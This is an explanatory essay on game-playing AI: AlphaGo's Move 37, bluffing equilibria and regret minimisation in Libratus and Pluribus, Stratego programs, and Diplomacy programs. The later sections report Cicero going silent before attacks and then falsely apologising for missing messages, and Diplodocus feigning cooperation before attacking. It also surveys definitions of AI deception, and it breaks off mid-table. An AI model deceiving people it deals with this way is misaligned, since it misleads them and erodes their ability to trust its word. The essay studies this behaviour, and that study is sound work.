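Engines can be wrong, but the developer's account of their weaknesses gives some reason to trust them here. He says they are weakest at calculating long, sharp tactical sequences and extremely good at evaluating positions with many reasonable moves. Move 37 was played in a position of the second kind. There were no critical tactics to solve, and the possible continuations were easy to see. The hard part was judging whether the resulting position would be good over the next 50 to 100 moves, which no person or program could do by calculation alone.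 Hassabis's "foresight" is therefore better understood as good judgement about a type of position than as a plan for where the stone would be useful a hundred moves later.

The move may still have hurt Lee by unsettling him or using up his time. Twelve minutes is a tenth of the two hours each player had, and he was in overtime when he made the mistakes Yoo described. But Lee also used up his two hours in the third, fourth and fifth games, so he might well have run short in the second even without move 37.

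### Whether it was creative

Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but Move 37 changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said. Silver agrees, arguing that the move was a new idea that people had not anticipated and now consider reasonable.

In the documentary about the match, a DeepMind engineer called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell University, largely agrees. Programmers had used the same kind of tree search in Go since the 2000s. AlphaGo's policy learned from human games by standard methods, and its self-play training used a basic algorithm that rewards moves from won games and penalises moves from lost ones. AlphaGo's contribution was to combine these parts at a very large scale and with careful engineering. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* likewise finds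 no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in its algorithms.

*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues instead that an unfamiliar move should not have surprised anyone. Go is so complex that it would have been stranger if AlphaGo had played itself millions of times and mastered only the kinds of moves that people already played. This is a good reason to expect some new moves, but it would not have helped anyone predict a shoulder hit on the fifth line.

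Part of the disagreement is about what words like "intuition" and "creativity" mean. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion complains that before the match, people said computers could not play Go well because they had no intuition, and after AlphaGo won, they concluded that it must have some. A match can't test whether a program has intuition or creativity unless someone defines them beforehand.

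Margaret Boden's definition of creativity, which predates AlphaGo, requires an idea to be new, surprising and valuable. Move 37 was plainly surprising, and it was valuable, since a much stronger program rates it as one of several good choices. It may not have been historically new. The estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it doesn't show that nobody had ever played a similar move, and the same estimate applied to Lee's own move 78, which helped him win the fourth game. Commentators' reactions and Silver's account suggest that the idea was at least outside what professionals played at the time. Move 37 was therefore probably creative by Boden's definition, though not in a way that separates programs from people. KataGo's developer places it on a continuum with the surprising moves that top professionals find through intuition and that most strong amateurs would never consider.

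The simplicity of AlphaGo's methods doesn't count against the creativity of its fifth-line shoulder hit, because Boden's three conditions apply to the idea, not the process that produced it. The simplicity does suggest that other programs should be able to find the same idea, and KataGo did. AlphaGo's human-trained policy gave the move a prior of 0.01%, which the search had to overcome. KataGo's network, which learned mainly through self-play, gives it a prior about 2,500 times as high before any search, so the move is an ordinary candidate for a program trained that way.

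Hassabis still calls the move creative, but he sets a higher standard for "true original invention". To meet it, a program would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it.

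## Bluffing in poker and Stratego

Unlike a good move in Go, which is still good if the opponent sees it coming, a bluff works only while the opponent is unsure. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), Samuel Sokota, who led the work on Ataraxos, says, "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it." Bluffing more often therefore makes each bluff worth less.

The programs that have beaten leading players at poker and Stratego bluff, even though their designers gave them no model of human psychology. Poker players often describe bluffing as a matter of nerve and reading other people, but hidden information is enough to make it worthwhile, as a game with a single bet can show.

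### A game with one bet

Suppose two players have already put money into a pot and only one bet remains. The bettor is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and only the bettor knows which. The caller always has a middling hand, which beats the weak hand and loses to the strong one. The bettor can check, and the stronger hand takes the pot, or bet *b* times the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller can fold, giving up the pot, or call by matching the bet.

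A bettor who never bluffs gains nothing by betting, because every bet comes from a strong hand and the caller always folds. The bettor wins the pot half the time, for an average of half a pot. Betting every hand is no better, because the caller then always calls. With a pot-sized bet, the bettor wins two pots with a strong hand and loses one pot with a weak hand, which again averages half a pot.

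The best strategy is to bluff with some of the weak hands. Let $q$ be the share of bets that are bluffs. Calling a bluff wins the pot and the bettor's bet, or $1+b$, and calling a strong hand loses $b$, so a call is worth on average

$$q(1+b) - (1-q)b$$

A fold is worth zero. If $q$ is high the caller should always call, and if it is low the caller should always fold. The bettor does best at the point where the two are equal:

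$$q = \frac{b}{1+2b}$$

The caller's strategy follows in the same way. A bluff wins one pot if the caller folds and loses $b$ if the caller calls, while checking a weak hand wins nothing. If the caller folds a fraction $f$ of the time, bluffing and checking are equally good when $f = (1-f)b$, which gives

$$f = \frac{b}{1+b}$$

A caller who folds more often than this lets the bettor profit by bluffing with every weak hand. If the caller folds less often, the bettor should bet only strong hands.

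| Size of bet (pots) | Bluffs as a share of bets | How often the caller folds | Bettor's average winnings (pots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 40% | 67% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 48% | 91% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 49% | 95% | 0.98 |

The two percentages depend only on the size of the bet, so they are the same whether the players are calm or terrified.

The table also shows why huge bets are hard to answer. Against a bet of ten pots, the caller has the better hand almost half the time but should still fold ten times out of eleven. Mistakes also cost more. If the caller calls ten percentage points too often, and the bettor notices and stops bluffing, each strong hand earns an extra tenth of a pot with a pot-sized bet and a whole extra pot with a ten-pot bet.

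Bigger bets always earn more in this game because the bettor's strong hand can't lose. In real poker the opponent sometimes has an even stronger hand, so huge bets make sense only when the opponent is very unlikely to have a hand that beats the bettor's strong ones.

The one-bet game also understates how much the caller can lose through mistakes. If the bettor bluffs at exactly the right rate, calling and folding are worth the same, so the caller loses nothing by choosing either. In full poker the caller can have many different hands. Calling with a hand that loses even to some bluffs, or folding one that beats many of the bettor's strong hands, costs money even against an opponent who never adjusts to the caller's play.

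### How regret minimisation learns to bluff

Nobody can work out these frequencies by hand for full poker, so designers use *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a form of self-play that finds them by trial and error. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), every competitive Texas hold'em program of at least the previous six years had used some version of this method to compute its strategy.

For each action at each decision, the program keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much more it would have earned by always choosing that action there than it earned with its actual strategy. In each round, the program plays a hand against itself and then reviews one player's decisions. It has access to both players' strategies, so it can calculate what the actions it did not take would have earned, which is why the name includes "counterfactual".

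Let $v_t(a)$ be the value of action $a$ in round $t$, and $p_t(a)$ the probability with which the program chose it. The regret $R(a)$ changes as follows:

$$R_t(a) = R_{t-1}(a) + v_t(a) - \sum_{a'} p_t(a')\,v_t(a')$$

The sum at the end is the average value of the strategy the program used. The program then has to turn its regrets into a strategy for the next round. The most common method is *regret matching*, which chooses each action in proportion to its positive regret:

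$$p_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_t(a),\,0)}{\sum_{a'} \max(R_t(a'),\,0)}$$

If no action has positive regret, the program chooses at random.

The one-bet game with a bet of two pots shows how this produces bluffs. Assume that strong hands always bet, so the bettor only has to learn how to play weak hands. In the first round both players act at random. The caller calls half the time, so a bluff is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 pots, while a check is worth zero. The bettor bluffs half the time and checks half the time, for an average of −0.25 pots. The regret is therefore −0.25 for bluffing and +0.25 for checking, so under regret matching the bettor never bluffs in the second round. The caller always folds in the second round, because two thirds of the bets in the first round came from strong hands and calling lost money.

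In the second round the bettor checks all its weak hands and wins nothing with them, when a bluff would have won the whole pot. The regret for bluffing rises by 1, to 0.75, and the regret for checking stays at 0.25, so in the third round the bettor bluffs with 75% of its weak hands. It has learned to bluff only because its opponent, a copy of itself, was folding too much.

The strategies then keep swinging. Once bluffs are common enough, calling becomes profitable, so the caller starts to call and bluffing becomes less attractive. However, the average strategy over all rounds approaches the equilibrium for a bet of twice the pot, in which the bettor bluffs with two thirds of the weak hands and the caller folds two thirds of the time.

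### Libratus

Full two-player no-limit hold'em has far too many decisions for this method to visit them all. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes the three parts of Libratus that handled this problem, none of which used records of human play.

The first part is the *blueprint*, a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. Libratus treated similar bets as the same bet, so that $101 counted as $100. In the last two of the four betting rounds, it also grouped similar hands, which reduced the 2.4 billion possible card combinations in the final round to 1.25 million groups. Together, these simplifications cut the game from 10<sup>161</sup> decision points to about 10<sup>12</sup>, as Brown and Sandholm report in their shorter paper on the program. Libratus then ran a version of regret minimisation that samples parts of the game instead of going through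 all of it. Skipping most of the actions that had already done very badly made this about three times faster.

The blueprint was detailed in the first two betting rounds but coarse in later ones. When a hand reached the third round, the second part, *subgame solving*, calculated a finer strategy for the rest of that hand while the opponent waited.

Search is harder in poker than in Go. A Go program can search from the current position without considering how the players got there. In poker, the right number of bluffs at the end of a hand depends on which hands the program would have played the same way up to that point, and on what the opponent could have gained by playing differently earlier. A program that solves the end of a hand in isolation can produce a strategy that looks excellent but is easy to exploit.

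Libratus guarded against this by letting the simulated opponent choose, for each hand it might have, between playing on against the new strategy and taking a fixed payment equal to what that hand was worth under the blueprint. If a hand could earn more than its payment against the new strategy, the simulated opponent would play on with it, and the solver would have to correct the strategy. Brown and Sandholm proved that, in a version of this method, if the estimated payments are off by at most Δ, the resulting strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than that of the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the recalculated parts of the game.

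They also tested the idea on cut-down versions of poker. In one, the unsafe method, which solves the end of the hand on its own, raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the safe method reduced it to about 10. In another, the unsafe method did better than the safe one. In each hand that reached the third round, Libratus used the unsafe method once, at the start of that round, and the safe method after that.

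Subgame solving also dealt with unexpected bet sizes. If an opponent bet $150 and Libratus had planned only for $100 and $200, it solved a new subgame for exactly $150. In a small test game, exploitability was 1,465 when the program rounded the bet to a familiar size and 119 when it solved a new subgame. Libratus also changed its own bet sizes by up to 8% from one hand to the next.

Subgame solving made Libratus much stronger. The blueprint alone roughly tied with Baby Tartanian8, the team's previous program and the best of its time, losing by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand with a margin of error of 15. With subgame solving, Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28.

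The third part was the *self-improver*. In the first two betting rounds, Libratus normally rounded an opponent's bet to a size in its blueprint, and opponents could look for sizes that made this rounding a weakness. Each night, the self-improver looked for first-round bets that opponents had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It picked three, calculated strategies for them, and added those that were ready by morning.

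*Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017) explains that the self-improver used opponents' bets to find gaps in Libratus's own strategy, rather than weaknesses in theirs, and the repairs worked against any opponent. Some of the overnight calculations were a partial exception. They assumed that the opponent would always use the new bet size, which Brown and Sandholm concede "can be viewed as more risky and even exploitative". Libratus used those results only if the opponent did use that size most of the time.

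### The 2017 match and the overbets

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh against four specialists in the two-player game (Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou). Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they shared another $120,000 according to their results against the program, which gave them good reason to try hard. Libratus beat all four individually and won an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand overall. The big blind was $100, so this was $14.70 a hand, or about $1.8 million in chips over the match. If the hands are treated as independent, the probability of such a result by luck is about 0.0002.

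Poker professionals had reason to expect a different outcome, because an earlier program had lost a similar match in 2015. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Noam Brown recalls people telling the team they had not believed anyone could beat top players by such a margin.

Libratus also bet in surprising ways. People usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot, and poker players call anything larger than the pot an *overbet*. Libratus could bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, according to Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, and it made extreme bets in situations where people never had. Brown remembers professionals with the second-best possible hand spending five minutes trying to decide whether the program had the best one or was bluffing.

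In the same interview Brown mentions bets of around $10,000 into a pot of $100, or 100 times the pot. He was speaking six years after the match, so the 2017 figure of 20 times the pot is probably more reliable. The difference hardly affects the explanation. In the one-bet game, 50% of bets of 100 times the pot should be bluffs, and the caller should fold 99% of the time. For bets of 20 times the pot, the figures are 49% and 95%.

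Weak players had long made overbets by pushing all their chips in for no good reason, and Brown thinks strong players ignored the overbet because they associated it with bad play. Libratus used it with a suitable mixture of strong hands and bluffs, which is much harder. Sandholm and Brown say that people can manage only one or two bet sizes in a given situation, while the program could balance about ten.

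The professionals clearly had not expected this style of play, but there is less evidence that it surprised the designers. They had chosen most of Libratus's available bet sizes, mainly based on what earlier programs did, and had included multiples of the pot. Training determined how often Libratus used each size and with which hands. Brown said he knew the program was doing well when he saw the experts struggle, but he was describing its strength, so we can't infer from his comment whether he had expected so many overbets.

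Dharna and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently strong program will exploit patterns in human expectations. Libratus is a poor example of this. It kept no statistics on its opponents' play and did not use their cards, even those shown at the end of a hand. By agreement, it also ignored how long they took to act, although the professionals were free to study its timing. Human inexperience with overbets may well have increased its winnings, but Libratus did not overbet for that reason. Apart from the overnight repairs, it would have played the same way against a copy of itself.

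The professionals also had the unusual advantage of receiving a log at the end of each day that showed the cards Libratus had held in every hand. Brown estimates that poker players normally see an opponent's cards in only about a third of hands. The four players split 120,000 hands between them, so the logs covered around 6,000 hands a day, enough to study how often the program bluffed in common situations.

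Such a log would not help against an exact equilibrium strategy. A caller who knows that 48% of bets of ten times the pot are bluffs still doesn't know whether a particular bet is one. Libratus only approximated an equilibrium, so the logs could have revealed weaknesses, and the professionals had almost three weeks to find them. Their failure is better evidence of a sound strategy than an ordinary match would provide, but weaker evidence than a measurement of exploitability, partly because the program repaired some of its gaps each night.

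### Pluribus and the donk bet

Pluribus extended this approach to six players in 2019. Like Libratus, it computed a blueprint by regret minimisation and improved on it with search during play. Its blueprint took 12,400 core hours to compute, compared with about six million for that of Libratus. The computation ran for eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in the cloud.

Pluribus needed less computation to train partly because it gave later rounds of training more weight. In ordinary regret minimisation, the first round, when the program plays at random, still has 1% of the influence after 100 rounds. Pluribus weighted each early round in proportion to its number, so after 100 rounds the first had only 2/(100 × 101) of the influence, or about 0.02%.

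Libratus had searched only when it could calculate all the way to the end of a hand. With six players that takes too long, so Pluribus had to stop earlier and estimate what would happen next. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show how this can go wrong. Suppose one player chooses first, in secret, and assumes that the other will play all three options equally often. Each choice then has a value of zero, so the search might settle on always playing rock, which a real opponent would soon beat by switching to paper.

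Pluribus avoided this by letting every player choose among four ways of continuing after the point where the search stopped. One was the blueprint, and the others were versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. A lopsided strategy would do badly against at least one of these, so the search favoured a balanced one. Before acting, Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it could have, then looked up the action for the hand it held. This stopped it from betting only with its best hands, for example, which opponents would quickly have noticed.

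None of this guarantees an equilibrium with six players. Regret minimisation still ensures that, in the long run, the program does as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have done against the same play.

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 that included all four of Libratus's opponents. Its strategy was fixed, and each professional kept the same alias throughout, so the others could learn that player's habits. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. A program that was only breaking even would have reached that rate about 3% of the time. The win rate includes a statistical correction that removes much of the luck of the cards. Without it, the team could have learned very little from 10,000 hands.

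In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies did not know who they were playing, so they could not team up. Pluribus won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Its lead over Ferguson alone could have been luck. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than these professionals, though its exact advantage is uncertain.

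Pluribus made *donk bets* far more often than professionals do. A donk bet is a bet that opens a new betting round, made by a player who ended the previous round by calling. Players regard it as a beginner's mistake, and the usual advice is to wait, because the opponent who bet last has shown strength and will often bet again. Pluribus's play did support the conventional wisdom against limping, which means entering a hand by just matching the big blind. It limped early in its training but gradually stopped, except in the small blind, the position that has already paid half the amount.

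Pluribus's agreement with the conventional view of limping is some evidence for that view, since the program trained without human games. Pluribus also won while making donk bets, which shows that they can be part of a strong strategy. But nobody knows how close Pluribus was to the best possible play, and it might have won as much, or more, with fewer donk bets. A person who copied them without the rest of the strategy could lose money, because their value depends on which hands a player makes them with.

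Pluribus's bet sizes and randomness impressed the professionals. Michael Gagliano said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) that Pluribus made several plays "that humans simply are not making at all". Elias thought its main strength was consistently mixing its actions at random, which people also try to do but mostly can't. If he is right, Pluribus benefited from a human weakness even though it wasn't designed to look for weaknesses.

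### From DeepNash to Ataraxos

Players bluff often in Stratego, even though it has no betting. They secretly arrange their pieces and then take turns moving them, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it battles an enemy piece. The higher rank usually wins the battle, and capturing the enemy's Flag wins the game. A player can therefore advance a weak piece as if it were a strong one and hope that the opponent retreats. As in poker, this bluff works only if the player sometimes moves strong pieces the same way.

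The poker methods are hard to apply to Stratego. Pluribus went through every possible hand, but a Stratego army has too many possible arrangements for any program to go through them all.

DeepMind's DeepNash, from 2022, was the first program to play the full game of Stratego at a high level. It learned through self-play with an added penalty for straying too far from a reference strategy, which helps to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes how the program repeatedly solved this modified game and used each solution as its next reference strategy. The article also notes that a player with fewer pieces can be ahead if more of them are still unidentified, and that DeepNash made several humanlike tactical decisions.

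DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games that its team counted on the website Gravon. Sokota and colleagues argue that this overstated its strength. Most strong players had already left the site, and those who remained did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses specific to one. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Sokota's team had an interest in this comparison because it built a rival program, but it offered to arrange a match. DeepMind replied that the DeepNash code no longer worked.

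The team described Ataraxos in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the research on 30 September 2026. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. Ataraxos also searches during play, which DeepNash effectively did not do.

Ataraxos uses a belief network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Its designers trained this network on games that the finished program had played against itself. The true identity of every piece is known in those games, so the network could learn how each type of piece tends to move. It guesses the hidden pieces one at a time and takes its earlier guesses into account. For example, if it has already placed the opponent's only Marshal, the strongest piece, it will not place another.

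During the match, the program spent about 1.3 seconds on each move. In that time it simulated 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves deep, using its own policy to choose moves for both sides. It then shifted its policy towards the moves with better results and picked one at random according to the adjusted probabilities, which helped to keep it unpredictable.

The belief network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces as if the opponent were a copy of Ataraxos rather than a person. This could have been a serious weakness, since people arrange and move their pieces differently. The designers tried to reduce the problem by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, a standard way to improve a network's performance on unfamiliar cases.

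In the team's tests, the program had an Elo rating of 2095 without search and 2218 with it. With search, the rating was only 2148 if the program guessed the hidden pieces as though the opponent had been moving at random. The margins of error for 2218 and 2148 overlap slightly, so the benefit of the learned guesses is likely but not certain. The rating fell much further, to 1733, when the team removed the penalty for letting the search depart from the trained policy. The search had started to rely on quirks of its simulated opponent that other opponents did not share.

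Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer by 15 wins to one, with four draws, and won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. The team also built a version for Barrage Stratego, a shorter game with eight pieces a side in which good play requires more bluffing and risk. Its margins were smaller in that game. Without search, it beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with three draws. With search, it won a later series by 31 to 14, with five draws, even though he had already played 50 games in which to learn its style. Hidden information is no longer a barrier in some other games either. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board.

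### What experts noticed about its bluffs

Stratego players who studied Ataraxos noticed that it used some common bluffs sparingly but made others that people consider far too risky. It also took gambles that struck them as arrogant. They found its pieces harder to identify than a person's because its ordinary moves revealed little about them.

Ataraxos also used unusual starting positions. It often put valuable pieces at or near the front and hid its Flag in a back corner, which people consider difficult to defend. It surrounded the Flag with Bombs, a familiar defence, in about two thirds of its arrangements. An opponent who finds a cluster of Bombs therefore can't be sure that the Flag is behind them.

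The risky bluffs in Stratego resemble the overbets of Libratus. In both games, experts had ruled out a kind of play because it loses heavily when it fails, which can be a mistake. In the one-bet game, a bluff with ten pots at stake is worth making if the opponent folds often enough, and the opponent has to fold often because calling is so expensive. Something similar may be true of attacking with a weak Stratego piece, if the defender would lose a great deal by guessing wrong. This is only a plausible explanation, because nobody has calculated the right frequencies for Stratego.

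Ataraxos's designers also trained it to stay unpredictable. Early on, they penalised it for favouring particular moves too strongly, then gradually relaxed the penalty. When they relaxed it too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. Bluffing needs this randomness because a bluff that always comes in the same situation soon stops working.

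These observations about style come from players looking back on the games. Sokota and colleagues report them without counting how often each bluff occurred or comparing the numbers with human games, so it is hard to say how unusual the program's bluffing was. The Ataraxos website has recordings of all 20 games against Niemeijer, so someone could check. Players also said that Ataraxos seemed "preternaturally lucky" because it always had the right piece in the right place. Luck is unlikely to explain 15 wins in 20 games. Opponents who could not read its pieces would often have attacked the wrong ones, which would have looked like luck to them.

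## Misleading human allies in Diplomacy

Diplomacy players need allies to make progress, but only one of them can win outright. A player often has the most to gain from misleading people whose help they will need again. In poker and Stratego, by contrast, players have no reason to trust their opponents, so bluffing doesn't damage goodwill.

Each of the seven players controls a European power and starts with three or four of the map's 34 supply centres and one army or fleet per centre. Every turn, the players negotiate in private and then write secret orders. All units are equally strong, so an attack by one unit on another normally fails. It succeeds if a second unit supports the attacker and the defender has no support. The supporting unit can belong to another player. Much of the negotiation is about this support, and no promise is binding.

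A player who controls 18 centres wins. If nobody does, a common scoring system gives each player the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squares. The average score is always one seventh, or about 14%. A player with ten centres against six rivals with four each scores 100 / (100 + 6 × 16), or 51%. Taking two centres from one of those rivals raises the score to 63%, so a player can gain a lot by betraying an ally at the right moment.

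### Training programs to play with people

Self-play from scratch worked for Go and poker but works badly for Diplomacy with human players. Meta (2022) explains that cooperation requires predicting what people will actually do, instead of what perfect copies of the program would do. An earlier Meta program, DORA, learned without data from human games and was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but did poorly with people in the full game. One expert who reviewed its play thought it did not account for players who would rather take revenge than make their best move.

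Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe how Diplodocus dealt with this problem in the version without messages. They first trained a policy to imitate human games. Diplodocus then improved through self-play, with a penalty for straying from the imitation policy. Once its calculation for a turn has settled, it gives each set of orders $a$ a probability

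$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability under the imitation policy, $Q(a)$ the expected score, and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull towards human play.

Suppose people play a quiet set of orders 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the bold one is worth two percentage points more. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the formula gives the bold orders a probability of 12%. This rises to 45% at 0.01 and practically 100% at 0.0001.

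Diplodocus predicts each player's orders using $\lambda$ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, a range that covers both conventional and calculating players. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with $\lambda$ at 0.0001. It therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from the others but can depart from such behaviour almost freely itself.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which combines a similar planner with a language model trained on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. Before Cicero writes to a player, the planner selects the orders Cicero intends to give. It also selects the orders that would help Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly give. The language model then writes a message to fit both sets of orders.

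To teach the model this link, the researchers had to label each human message with orders. The orders players actually gave would have been poor labels because people lie. If a player promised support and then attacked, the model would have learned to promise support when planning an attack. The researchers instead used a second model, trained without the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, to infer the orders each message implied. A false promise of support was therefore labeled "support". During play, the planner supplied Cicero's real plan for the turn, so the message should describe that plan.

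Cicero then filtered the messages:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense and together rejected 53% of messages in live games.
- A consistency check rejected 19% of messages because they made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely.
- A value filter estimated how each message would change the recipient's orders, and so Cicero's expected score. Its main purpose was to stop Cicero from revealing its plans to the player it was about to attack. The filter compared eight candidates and, if their estimated values differed enough, dropped the worst three. The designers set it to act about 15% of the time.

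### Results against people

Meta tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs, including DORA, played 50 games each, with six human opponents per game. The human players knew that each game included one program but not which player it was. The organisers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion.

The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, each with a standard error of four percentage points, and ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 participants with at least five games. The person ranked second averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of six points, so the gap between that player and the top program could easily be luck. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus outperforms the best human players. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd.

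Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

Like DeepNash's opponents on Gravon, Cicero's did not know they were playing a program, so they could not look for its weaknesses or gang up on it. In an earlier experiment without messages, several people had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

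Dharna and colleagues describe both programs as superhuman, but these results do not support that description. Diplodocus played at least as well as the experts in its tournament, and Cicero was clearly much better than the average player in its league. Neither has been shown to be stronger than the best human players, and the Cicero paper claims only "human-level" play.

Cicero was also weaker at cooperation than its scores suggest. In the league games, an average of 2.6 support orders per game between Cicero and another player matched the move the supported player made, compared with 3.5 for human players. Cicero's figure would have been 2.1 if it had kept the orders it planned before any conversation. A later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), confirms that Cicero can win most games but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion.

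### Diplodocus's unexpected strategies

Markus Zijlstra, the Diplomacy expert on the Cicero team, told Dharna and colleagues about several strategies that experienced players would usually avoid.

Germany is traditionally an army power, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets in the early game and attacked Scandinavia. Zijlstra calls this "extremely unintuitive", because the fleets were little use for defence and left Germany's western border open to France. The strategy was very effective. Most French players could have attacked but did not, because they saw no threat in a Germany made up of fleets.

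This strategy depended on a human misjudgement. Libratus learned without human data, but Diplodocus learned its value estimates in games where the other players behaved somewhat like people, so it was better placed to benefit from such a mistake. If human French players rarely attack a naval Germany, its estimates could reflect that, though nobody has checked whether they did.

In another game, Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland, which is normally a disaster because players can build new units only at home. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra says Diplodocus often gave up areas people consider vital and pushed into others that were easier to defend.

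Other experts disagreed about how good this style was. Meta asked three experts to judge games without knowing which program had played. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program. But one called the other version "very weak" because it left its own position for "questionable adventures" that generally failed. In one of these, it played England and went to Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh. Another expert said the same version made plays that no one would expect from a person but that were stronger than a person's. Zijlstra's England game is one memorable success, so it can't show how often the strategy worked.

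Diplodocus also misled Zijlstra through its moves alone. He was playing Austria, and Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his, although this had no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this to mean "I want to work with you". When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

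Diplodocus may not have planned the sequence as a trap, even though it looks like one. Its search covered only the current turn and used a value estimate for later turns. One blind reviewer noticed that the program seemed to reassess its alliances every turn, which sometimes wasted its friendly signals. The support orders may have had a high value because they tended to make neighbours lower their guard. Or Diplodocus may have been cooperating until Zijlstra's weaker defence made an attack more valuable.

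### Cicero's silence and its excuse

Cicero's messages generally matched its plans, but Zijlstra noticed that it often stopped writing to players when it was about to attack or annoy them. It sometimes also went quiet when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested a plan that was worse for Cicero. On the next turn it often apologised, saying it had not seen the message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Players frequently accepted this as an honest mistake and kept working with Cicero, which was by then in a better position. The excuse worked less well when Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person.

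Zijlstra attributes the silence to the value filter. Cicero would generate messages that were honest about its plan, and the filter would reject all of them as harmful to Cicero's interests. This can't be the whole explanation, because the published filter dropped at most three messages out of eight. Either the other filters removed the rest, or Cicero generated no messages.

Both are plausible. The designers warn that hostile plans sometimes put the language model in situations unlike those it had learned from, since people rarely announce an attack to the victim. Its messages would then often be poor, and the nonsense classifiers would reject more of them. At the average rejection rate of 53%, the chance that eight independent messages all fail is 0.53<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.6%, so Cicero would often be silenced this way only if the rate were much higher when its plans were hostile.

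Cicero's rules for starting conversations also favoured its allies. In the first two years of each game, it tried to write to everyone at the start of every turn. After that, a rule prompted it to write to players with whom it planned to exchange support or attack a common enemy, but no such rule covered the players it planned to attack. A separate model, trained on human habits, could still start or continue conversations with them, but it did not take Cicero's plans into account.

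The excuse probably came from the training data. Zijlstra presumes that people often say something similar after a silence. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the same kind of problem in the Cicero paper. The language model invented details about its personal life, earlier games and trouble with the website, because human players often discuss these things. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", but an apology for missing a message could easily contain none of them.

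The other filters were unlikely to block the excuse. The consistency check compared messages with Cicero's planned orders, and an excuse about the previous turn need not contradict them. The value filter may even have favoured the excuse, because an apology can make the recipient's next orders friendlier. However, Cicero modelled only a message's effect on orders in the current turn, not its later effect on the relationship. This may be why it sometimes overused the excuse.

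### What deception requires

Deception is usually defined in terms of intention. On the traditional definition of lying, for example, a liar says something they believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. Applying this to a program requires deciding whether the program has beliefs and intentions.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid that question by defining deception functionally, as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They argue that the test for managing risk should be whether a program's behaviour would count as deceptive in a person.

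Ward and colleagues take a third approach, defining belief and intention formally but entirely through behaviour. Under the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), agent S deceives agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it. Roughly, S intends an outcome if S would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway. For example, a weak player who acts strong to prevent an attack would have no reason to pretend if the opponent were certain not to attack.

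These accounts give different answers for a poker bluff, Diplodocus's feint against Zijlstra and Cicero's excuse:

| | Intention | Functional | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
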